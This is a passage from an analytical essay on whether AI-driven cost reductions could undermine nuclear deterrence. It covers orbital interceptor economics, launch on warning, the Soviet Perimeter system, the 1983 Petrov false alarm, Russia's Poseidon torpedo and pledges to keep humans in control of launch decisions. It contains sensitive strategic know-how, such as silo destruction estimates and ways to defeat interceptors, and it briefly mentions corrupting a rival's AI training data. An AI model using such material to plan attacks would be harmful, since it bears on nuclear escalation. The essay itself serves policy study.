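A superpower could easily afford $5.5 billion. But the physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile with a 100-second burn would need to be only 5 percent heavier, and an earlier American panel heard that a 60-second burn would reduce the payload by less than a fifth. At Pimpale's price, cancelling one silo's missile would cost $50 million in the first row and about $1 billion in the last. A Chinese silo costs roughly $30 million by the earlier estimate, so if China built faster-burning missiles, cancelling each one would probably still cost more than its silo.

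This calculation assumes an intact silo field, but Pimpale wants to stop only the missiles that survive a first strike. CBO's figures imply that a defence needs about 780 satellites for each missile launched at the same time. At that ratio, the 100,000 interceptors Pimpale proposes, for about $20 billion, could engage about 128 missiles from one area, far more than a single submarine carries. Pimpale assumed a much less favourable 10,000 satellites per missile. If 100,000 interceptors did cost so little, stopping a badly weakened retaliation would be one of the more plausible parts of the scenario.

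The condition of the defender's forces also determines which countermeasures would still help. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended orbiting interceptors at a cost advantage of 40 to 1. China could also fire unarmed rockets that imitate a DF-31 to use up interceptors. Both methods need working launch sites, which a first strike might destroy. However, any missile that survives still has its fast-burning engine, and it can carry a separate small rocket for each warhead so that a late interception destroys only one of them.

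### How much of the price is engineering?

CBO's implied price of $24 million per satellite is about 120 times Pimpale's. How far AI could close that gap depends on how much of the money pays for intellectual work.

Pimpale examined the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and overheads such as finance, legal work and sales took 21 to 22 percent. The other 31 to 51 percent went to making and launching rockets, which includes office work as well as welding, materials and purchased parts.

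If AI did all the research and overhead work for free and other costs stayed the same, the total cost would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, the cost of making and launching rockets would also have to drop by between two thirds and four fifths. A hundredfold fall, as in the $100,000 interceptor, would leave 1 percent of the original price to cover metal, fuel and wages.

Pimpale answers that the price of purchased parts also includes a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its camera, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, whose cost is spread over a small number of units. This is a good argument that AI could bring large savings, but mass production would bring some of them even without AI.

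In a more detailed forecast, Pimpale predicts that the price of a ground-based interceptor would fall 23-fold, from $70 million to about $3 million. Pimpale thinks a company like SpaceX could cut the price to a quarter of today's without AI. The silo that holds the interceptor costs another $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, so AI would barely reduce that cost. Pimpale suggests keeping interceptors in shared batteries and fitting each interceptor with tens of kill vehicles, the part that hits the warhead. With 20 kill vehicles, a $3 million interceptor would cost $150,000 per shot, which is close to the price in the simple example.

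Launch accounts for about 70 percent of the cost of a slower satellite in the estimate by Lair and colleagues, because they assume an interceptor costs only $1.3 million. *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) reports the opposite view, which is more realistic if interceptors cost anything like existing ones, such as the American navy's SM-3 Block IIA at $27–30 million. Pimpale's total also assumes that launching a kilogram will cost $100, compared with about $4,200 for a commercial customer today. Reaching $100 depends mainly on a new reusable rocket.

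Testing limits how much time AI can save, as well as how much money. If flight tests take up a fifth of a programme's time, the programme can run at most five times as fast, even if AI makes everything else instantaneous. Pimpale accepts this limit and also doubts how much AI can help with mass production, because much manufacturing knowledge lies in workers' experience rather than in documents.

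### When the defender has AI too

The scenario assumes that the defender's costs stay the same. Suppose instead that AI divides the attacker's costs by A and the defender's by D. Starting from Pimpale's ratio of 10, the new ratio is

10 × D/A.

With A at 100 and D at 1, the ratio is 0.1, as before. If AI also makes the defender's missiles 20 times cheaper, the ratio is 2 and the defender keeps its advantage. Pimpale's result therefore depends on the gap between the two sides, which a defender can narrow without fully catching up.

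Openly available models make this easier. Pimpale expects Russia to depend on open models several years behind the frontier. But in late 2026, the best open models are only months behind the strongest public ones. A state still needs computers, engineers and factories to use them, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. Developers could also stop releasing open models if governments began to treat them as military secrets.

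China has less reason to worry about this than Russia does. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months, much less than the two to five years needed to build the weapons. If the lead stayed that short, China would match the AI the United States started with long before the weapons were finished. Pimpale expects the lead to grow, because better AI can speed up its own development, but admits that secrets now leak quickly between laboratories.

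*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion about China. It argues that a nuclear deterrent mainly gives a country time. China could use that time to automate its industry and strengthen its forces, which would give it more time, so even an American victory in the AI race would probably not break China's deterrent. Russia has many more warheads but almost no AI industry. The analysis predicts that it will become obsolete and that small nuclear powers will be even more exposed.

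The claim about Russia relies partly on economic decline, with the Soviet collapse as a precedent. But Winter-Levy noted on 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still can do little to make it give up anything it cares about. However far Russia declined, the United States would still have to find Russia's weapons or stop them in flight.

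### Building in plain sight

Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would weigh about a tonne each. A Falcon 9 rocket can carry 17.5 tonnes to low orbit, so launching them would take about 5,700 flights, or five a day for three years. A bigger rocket would need fewer flights, but rivals could still count the interceptors in orbit. Starlink, the largest constellation today, has about 10,500 satellites. A fifth of the interceptors would also need replacing every year, which would cost $4 billion even at Pimpale's price.

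Pimpale agrees that nobody could disguise a defence on this scale, though an attacker might try to pass off other weapons as part of an orbital data centre. A rival would therefore have some warning of the defence, which is the most important part of the plan.

How useful that warning is depends on what the defender builds. China took about ten years from deciding on its new silos to loading the first hundred or so, and a new class of submarine would also take too long. But Pimpale estimates that a state could put metal mesh over its launcher roads within weeks or months. Even sooner, it could send launchers out of garrison and put more submarines to sea, which would remove the easy targets a peacetime attack relies on.

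Pimpale accepts that a build-up would work in the short term but expects the leader to adapt faster at every step. His argument is more convincing for software than for hardware. The leader could send improved image recognition to every satellite within days. But if China replaced its missiles with ones that burned for 100 seconds, a constellation built for the DF-31 would need about 100,000 more satellites. Replacing the missiles would also take years, so China would have to start before the constellation was complete.

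### Doubts that prosperity and skill do not remove

Winter-Levy and Lalwani made their general case in *Foreign Affairs* before discussing it on 80,000 Hours. They think the attacker has the harder task even with much better technology, partly because crude measures can protect launchers. A defender that can't get a missile past the interceptors might also smuggle a weapon into the attacker's country or send one to its coast by underwater drone.

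Nobody can test a disarming strike, so an attacker would have to rehearse against models of its rival's networks. Winter-Levy pointed out that these models would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of secret systems. Testing malware on the real networks could look like the start of the attack.

A calculation shows why this matters for missile defence. Suppose 20 missiles survive, each with three warheads. One layer of the defence attacks the missiles as they rise, and a second attacks the warheads of any that get past. If each layer stops 90 percent of its targets and all failures are independent, there is a 58 percent chance that no warhead gets through. If each layer stops 95 percent, the chance rises to 87 percent, and if each stops 99 percent, it rises to 99.4 percent.

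A government tempted by the last figure because it believed in damage limitation would have to know, before trusting it, that each layer really stopped 99 percent of its targets and that no shared software fault or unfamiliar decoy could defeat both layers. Tests against its own missiles couldn't establish that. Lalwani doubted that a president would act on an AI system's report that it had found every Chinese weapon, even if the report expressed complete certainty.

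Winter-Levy conceded that very fast AI progress could change the result. If the leader can turn better AI into a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt, the rivals pass through "windows of vulnerability", periods in which their old countermeasures have failed and new ones aren't ready. Slow bureaucracies could create such a window even if AI progressed more gradually. Lalwani said governments should take very fast progress seriously even if they think it unlikely.

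Very fast AI progress helps the attacker most with tasks that require little building, such as analysing satellite images it already has. Missile defence would take longer because it would still need factories, launches and tests. Winter-Levy also expected armed forces to be slow to test and adopt a new capability when a mistake could start a nuclear war. But rivals couldn't safely assume such a delay, and might raise their alert levels as soon as they believed they were becoming vulnerable.

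### AI in the factory or machines making decisions

If Pimpale is right about costs, rivalry would force nuclear states to adopt AI. A state whose rival could offset each new missile for a tenth of the missile's cost would need AI to design cheaper missiles and decoys and to run its factories, but neither use would give AI authority over a nuclear weapon.

A state that couldn't keep up might try to slow the leader instead. Pimpale discusses cutting off the leader's chip supply, corrupting its AI training data and, in the extreme, attacking its data centres. A treaty could limit interceptors or satellites, but the leader would have little reason to sign one while its advantage was growing. These choices are dangerous or difficult, and none requires a state to delegate its launch decisions either.

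The state with the interceptors faces the clearest pressure to delegate. Lair and colleagues cite a 2003 American Physical Society study, which estimated that detecting a solid-fuel missile and working out its direction would take 45 seconds. With that delay, covering Hami would take 33,000 satellites. Allowing 30 more seconds for a person to decide would raise the number to about 51,000. Against missiles that burned for 100 seconds, the same pause would raise it from about 200,000 to 770,000, and against missiles that burned for 60 seconds, the pause would leave no time to intercept.

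A defender that built faster missiles would therefore give the attacker a strong reason to let a machine release interceptors. Lair and colleagues warn that a system reacting within 15 seconds would leave people effectively no time to decide and might attack a peaceful space launch. The attacker would be delegating a serious military decision, although a person could still control the nuclear weapons.

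## Launch on warning and automated retaliation

A state that fears a disarming first strike can also change how it decides to retaliate. It can fire before the attack lands (launch on warning), authorize field commanders in advance to launch, or install a system that passes on the launch order if its leaders die. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a set of essays in the Texas National Security Review, lists the first two among the likely responses to new threats. Both date from the Cold War, as does the best-known attempt to automate retaliation.

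### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter to retaliate if an American strike killed or cut off its leaders. Michael Horowitz describes the system in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. In most accounts, Perimeter had to detect a nuclear attack, notify the General Staff (the Soviet high command) and wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets to tell them to attack the United States.

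Accounts conflict about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. They also leave unclear how much choice the surviving officers would have had. Commanders could have decided not to launch if the rockets carried only the authority to do so, but they would have been expected to obey a launch order, with no superior left to question. If the rockets carried an order, a machine would have made the decision to launch.

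The American system for sending launch orders also automated their delivery to commanders in the field, but a person had to activate it first.

Perimeter's two conditions gave some protection against error. Suppose its sensors wrongly reported an attack once in 100 years, and the General Staff was out of contact 1 percent of the time. If these failures were independent, they would coincide about once in 10,000 years. But a single event, such as a huge accidental explosion near the command centre, could cause both at once.

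Perimeter might also have made Soviet leaders more patient. If they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths, they had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But they would have had to trust a system that nobody could test under real conditions.

### The false alarm of 1983

In September 1983 Oko, the Soviet early-warning system, showed five incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds.

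Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is hard to know, because Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and the officers and politicians above him would also have had to believe the warning. But they would have had only minutes to decide, with their watch officer telling them the attack was real.

Petrov relied on his idea of how the United States would start a nuclear war, which the sensors couldn't measure. Oko didn't use machine learning, but a modern replacement that did might have the same weakness. There are no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so engineers would have to use simulations. If the simulations left out some unusual reflection or fault, the software might misread it.

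False alarms can have very ordinary causes. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how the alert spread to other bases, and how an airfield in Wisconsin mistakenly sounded the alarm that meant war had begun. An officer noticed the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

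### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain prepares for nuclear retaliation with handwritten letters instead of an automated system. Each new prime minister writes one to the captain of each of the country's four missile submarines, and the crew locks it in a safe on board. In it, the prime minister can order the captain to retaliate, forbid it, or leave the choice to the captain. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

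The captain of a British missile submarine has to judge from far away whether the government still exists, reportedly in part by checking whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. A broken antenna or a jammed signal could mislead the crew, but they can keep listening for days because the enemy doesn't know where they are. The designers of the Soviet Perimeter system couldn't count on that much time, because missiles that survived the first wave of an attack might not survive the second.

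Britain's letters of last resort cost almost nothing, but they work only because Britain already has an expensive submarine at sea. They also weaken political control, because a dead prime minister can't respond to new facts. Iran's missile units seem to have fought under similar advance authority in 2026. Both governments prepared for the loss of their leaders by delegating the decision to other people.

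### Hiding weapons and speeding decisions

Perimeter and the British letters provide for retaliation if commanders are lost, while launch on warning deals with the short time available to respond to an attack. None of them makes a weapon harder to find. The table compares them with the countermeasures from earlier cases.

| What the attacker does | Launch on warning | Automatic order after an attack | Hiding, hardening or adding weapons |
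|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys silos | Helps if the warning comes in time | No help | Helps |
| Finds and hits mobile launchers | Helps if the missiles are ready to fire | No help | Helps |
| Sinks submarines with torpedoes | No help | No help | Helps |
| Kills or isolates the leaders | Helps if they decide first | Helps | Little help |
| Intercepts the retaliation | Helps by putting more missiles in the air | No help | Helps |

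Launch on warning can sometimes substitute for hiding, because an attacker gains nothing by locating a silo if the missile has left before the warhead arrives. But this works only when the sensors can detect the attack. Warning satellites and radars are designed to detect missiles, so they would have missed the drones that Ukraine launched from trucks at Russian bombers, and they can't detect a torpedo. A state whose weapons face that kind of attack has to protect them in other ways, however quickly it can make decisions.

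### China's early-warning counterstrike

Launch on warning would make up for much of the vulnerability of China's new silos. The Pentagon believes China is working towards it, under the name "early warning counterstrike".

China has some of the equipment it would need to launch on warning. According to Pentagon figures cited by Kristensen and colleagues, it probably had five early-warning satellites in early 2025 and is developing ground-based and airborne sensors. The satellites can detect a launch, and radars can then track the missiles and confirm where they are going. The Rocket Force practises responding to warning of a nuclear strike. The Pentagon also noted a test in September 2023 similar to the rapid salvo of December 2024.

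In an exercise in November 2021, a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual procedure was to move away, but the commander ordered the crews to stay in place and launch before the strike arrived. The published account doesn't say whether the battalion's real missiles were nuclear or conventional, but the exercise shows how a mobile unit with no time to hide might launch before it is hit.

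China's statements are more cautious. The November 2025 white paper says that China is improving "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", but Liang notes that this does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. In its April 2026 report to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, China said that it keeps its forces at a "moderate" level of alert. The Central Military Commission, through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces, raises that level when the country is under nuclear threat. China would launch a counterstrike if it "suffers a nuclear attack".

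The word "suffers" suggests that China would wait for the attack to land, though Beijing could read it to include missiles already in flight. Under that broader reading, China could launch on a false warning and unknowingly break its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

Western analysts describe six stages of Chinese alert. The first is the everyday condition. In the second and third, missile bases speed up their preparations and then reach maximum readiness. In the fourth, designated base commanders receive authority to launch, which they can use only after a formal order arrives. In the fifth, a preparatory order gives the timing and sends mobile units to their launch sites. The sixth is the launch order itself. The commission has to issue that order, so the earlier stages save time without letting a base commander launch independently.

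This sequence suits a crisis that builds over days. It's less useful against a surprise attack, because crews couldn't fetch warheads from storage and fit them to missiles with only half an hour's warning. To be able to launch on warning at any time, China would have to keep warheads on some missiles, which would mean trusting the Rocket Force with more control.

Kristensen and colleagues don't think the tests and exercises prove that China has changed its nuclear policy. China may only want to be able to disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis. For decades it has planned to arm its missiles in a crisis and fire them before an enemy could destroy them. The United States and Russia both keep silo-based missiles that they can launch on warning and call the practice stabilizing, so it would not be surprising if China wanted the same ability.

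Chinese leaders once thought that very few of their weapons needed to survive an attack. Zhang reports that Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. A leader who believes that can wait for an attack to land before retaliating, as long as a few missiles are likely to get through. If the Pentagon is right about early warning, Chinese leaders are no longer comfortable relying on so few.

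### The price of launching early

Launch on warning may be cheaper than building enough silos for some missiles to survive an attack. Suppose China loads all 320 of its new silos and the United States attacks them with the 875 warheads available in the earlier CSIS example. Almost no missiles would survive if China waited until after the attack to launch. If it had a 50% chance of launching them in time, the expected number to escape would be about 160.

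China could get the same average by building more silos. At the earlier estimate of an 88.8 percent chance of destroying a silo, 875 warheads aimed at separate silos would destroy 777. China would need about 940 loaded silos to have 160 left, or 620 more than it has. At $30 million each, the new silos would cost about $19 billion, not counting the missiles. That is a little more than the price of keeping one American missile submarine at sea. A warning system that worked half the time would be a better buy than the silos if it cost less than $19 billion.

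This is only a break-even figure because China hasn't published the cost of its satellites and radars. Additional silos would leave roughly 160 missiles after almost any attack of that size, whereas with launch on warning, either nearly all 320 would launch in time or almost none would. Launch on warning might still deter an attacker, since few leaders would accept an even chance of facing 320 missiles. But the attacker could improve its odds by first blinding the satellites or cutting the links to the silos.

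Launching early complements a buildup because each new silo adds another missile that can be launched before an attack lands. A threatened state also may not have to choose between cheap countermeasures and automation, since launch on warning can involve both. It may be cheaper than tunnels, silos or submarines, and it relies heavily on machines to detect an attack, though people can still decide how to respond.

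### The price of a false alarm

The larger drawback of launch on warning is the risk of starting a war by mistake. Suppose the chance of a real surprise attack is one in 1,000 each year, and the warning system never misses one. If the system also produces one serious false alarm every ten years, about 99 of every 100 serious alarms will be false, so a leader who launches on an alarm alone will almost certainly be wrong.

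People normally reject false alarms, as Petrov did. The yearly risk of an accidental launch is the number of serious false alarms per year multiplied by the chance that people act on one. The table uses invented figures to compare four arrangements. In the last three, AI has made false alarms a tenth as common.

| Who checks the warning | Serious false alarms | Chance of acting on one | Risk per year | Risk over 50 years |
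|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Officers without AI | 1 in 10 years | 1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Officers as careful as before | 1 in 100 years | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Officers who trust the AI more | 1 in 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Nobody | 1 in 100 years | 100% | 1% | 39% |

Better software reduces the danger only if officers stay sceptical of it. In the third row, their greater trust cancels the whole benefit. Psychologists call this over-reliance on machines "automation bias". Horowitz cites experiments in which people monitored a display, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid and some without. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

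Trained officers may do better than the people in those experiments. But an operator who has seen a system give correct answers for years has good reason to trust it, and may struggle to recognise the one time it is wrong.

Additional silos, decoys and submarines also carry risks, but they don't require a leader to respond to an unconfirmed alarm within minutes. If enough of a state's weapons would survive an attack, its leader can wait to find out whether any explosions have occurred.

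### Poseidon

Russia has taken a different approach to guaranteed retaliation with Poseidon, a large, uncrewed, nuclear-armed torpedo. President Vladimir Putin described it in 2018. In theory, a Poseidon could wait for years near an enemy's coast. According to reports cited by SIPRI, it will operate autonomously once Russia deploys it.

It's still unclear how far the project has progressed. Horowitz mentions disputes over whether the weapon exists and how close it is to deployment. Gebara (2026), testifying to the House of Representatives in April, listed a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed autonomous underwater vehicle among Russia's new nuclear systems. That suggests the United States takes the project seriously, but it doesn't establish that Russia has a weapon ready to use.

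Poseidon mainly counters missile defence, since interceptors in space can't stop a torpedo. It does little to save time, because at 100 km/h it would need two and a half days to travel 6,000 km. A Russian commander could therefore spend hours deciding whether to send it and hardly delay its arrival.

How much Russia delegates to Poseidon depends on how it deploys the weapon. If Poseidon stays in port or aboard a submarine until someone orders an attack, its software only has to steer it to the target. If it waits off a coast, sending it an order is difficult because radio barely penetrates seawater. The alternative is to have the software determine whether a war has begun, which would be as clear a case of delegation as Perimeter. There is no public evidence that Russia plans this.

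Uncrewed weapons are especially attractive to small nuclear powers. An uncrewed submarine has no crew to feed or rest, so a state with only a few submarines could keep more of them at sea. Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. The United States rejected the idea for its new B-21. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said he liked "the man in the loop", especially for nuclear missions.

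### Why militaries hold on to the decision

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in nuclear systems. A confident state can keep slow, familiar procedures, while a state that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes may accept a less reliable system because it is fast or durable.

The countries he discusses roughly fit this pattern. Senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for making AI central to nuclear operations. Russia has weaker conventional forces than the United States and may expect to depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war, which could explain its interest in uncrewed systems. He expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to find automation relatively tempting.

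He also gives reasons why even a worried military might refuse to delegate. Leaders want to control how a conflict escalates, and automated retaliation takes that choice away from them. Armed forces test important systems thoroughly, and AI is difficult to test for situations that have never occurred. They also want full control over weapons that can destroy cities, and a system that might fire by mistake doesn't meet the basic military requirement that a weapon should work.

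These are good reasons to doubt that fear alone leads to automation, but they rest on general ideas about how militaries behave. Horowitz admits that it is hard to make a strong empirical claim about the effects of AI in nuclear systems, "or even a weak one", because states have only begun to adopt it there.

Perimeter does not fit well with the simplest version of his argument. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines and mobile launchers, yet it still prepared to automate part of its retaliation. Its leaders may have trusted the weapons to survive but not the people who could order their use. Confidence in a second strike therefore depends on the survival of both, and adding missiles does little to protect the people.

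The type of government may also matter. Horowitz suggests that autocrats who distrust their officers might prefer an algorithm that can't disobey, although some would be just as unwilling to trust a machine. This makes his main hypothesis harder to test. The Soviet Union, which built Perimeter, was a dictatorship that also feared losing its command in an attack, so either factor could explain the system.

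He expects trust in AI to change over time. People tend to overestimate a new technology at first. After accidents and disappointments they may trust it too little, even once it has improved, before their expectations match what it can do. Overconfidence is the more obvious danger in a warning centre, but officers who are too suspicious of good software might ignore its evidence that an alarm is false.

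### Promises to keep humans in control

Several nuclear states have promised not to delegate the launch decision to machines. In a joint paper submitted to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in July 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over nuclear use. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, published that October, promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning and advice a president receives.

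In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, in the annual defence act, Congress declared it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The act sets no standard for how much a person must know or how much time they must have to think.

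The commitments have changed little since then. In June, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) described modest progress over two years and gave China's agreement with Biden as the example. It called the agreement a valuable first step and said that much work remained.

Russia has made no comparable public commitment. Horowitz lists France, China, Britain and the United States as having said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions, but not Russia. Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, but that doesn't settle what would happen after the president's death, the situation Perimeter was built for.

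Horowitz favours a wider agreement to keep a human in the loop for nuclear launches, but he thinks states that doubt their second-strike capability may be the least willing to sign, since automatic retaliation would be most valuable to them. Other governments would also struggle to check compliance, because they can count silos from space but can't see whether an officer is making a launch decision or confirming one that software has already made.

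### AI in warning and advice

AI already does some of the work that leads up to a nuclear decision. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret huge amounts of data. Scharre and Depp think AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in using it for conventional planning, intelligence and office work. These accounts can both be true, because a nuclear command can use AI to analyse data without using it in the launch process. The nuclear application Scharre and Depp mention is protecting command networks from cyberattack.

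Early warning is closer to the launch decision. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. AI could also compare the heat from a suspected launch with recordings of known missiles, or identify when a strange reading comes from a faulty sensor. The latter might have helped Petrov. Human operators still interpret the warnings.

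*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a September request for missile-defence software that combines radar, satellite images, video and secret intelligence. The Pentagon wants the software to show results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two, and to attach a confidence score to each alert. It should support several ways of working, from having an analyst check each result to full automation. The request concerns space and missile threats, not nuclear launch, but a president deciding whether to retaliate would want the same information.

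Horowitz points out that faster analysis could give leaders more time to think. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. The defender needs two minutes to detect it, five to check the warning, three to brief the president, and five to send the order and get its own missiles clear of the strike. That leaves the president 15 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the checking to 30 seconds, the president has nearly 20 minutes.

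If a submarine fires from close to the coast and its missile arrives in ten minutes, the same steps take five minutes longer than the flight. Even if checking were instant, the president would have no time to decide. The pressure to remove the human decision is strongest here, and AI that only advises can't relieve it. But a state can also prepare by keeping some missiles on submarines or on launchers away from their bases, where it doesn't have to launch them within ten minutes.

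AI in conventional forces can also affect nuclear decisions. SIPRI notes that American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. If AI helped an enemy disable them during a conventional war, American leaders might think that a nuclear strike was coming. Agahi cites the conventional strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about acting on machine-assisted assessments without properly checking the intelligence.

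The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* shares the concern of SIPRI's researchers that a human in the loop may have little real control. It recommends regular independent reviews of everything that could lead to an accidental or unauthorized launch. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaves largely as designed and that engineers can test it adequately, but these assumptions may not hold for AI.
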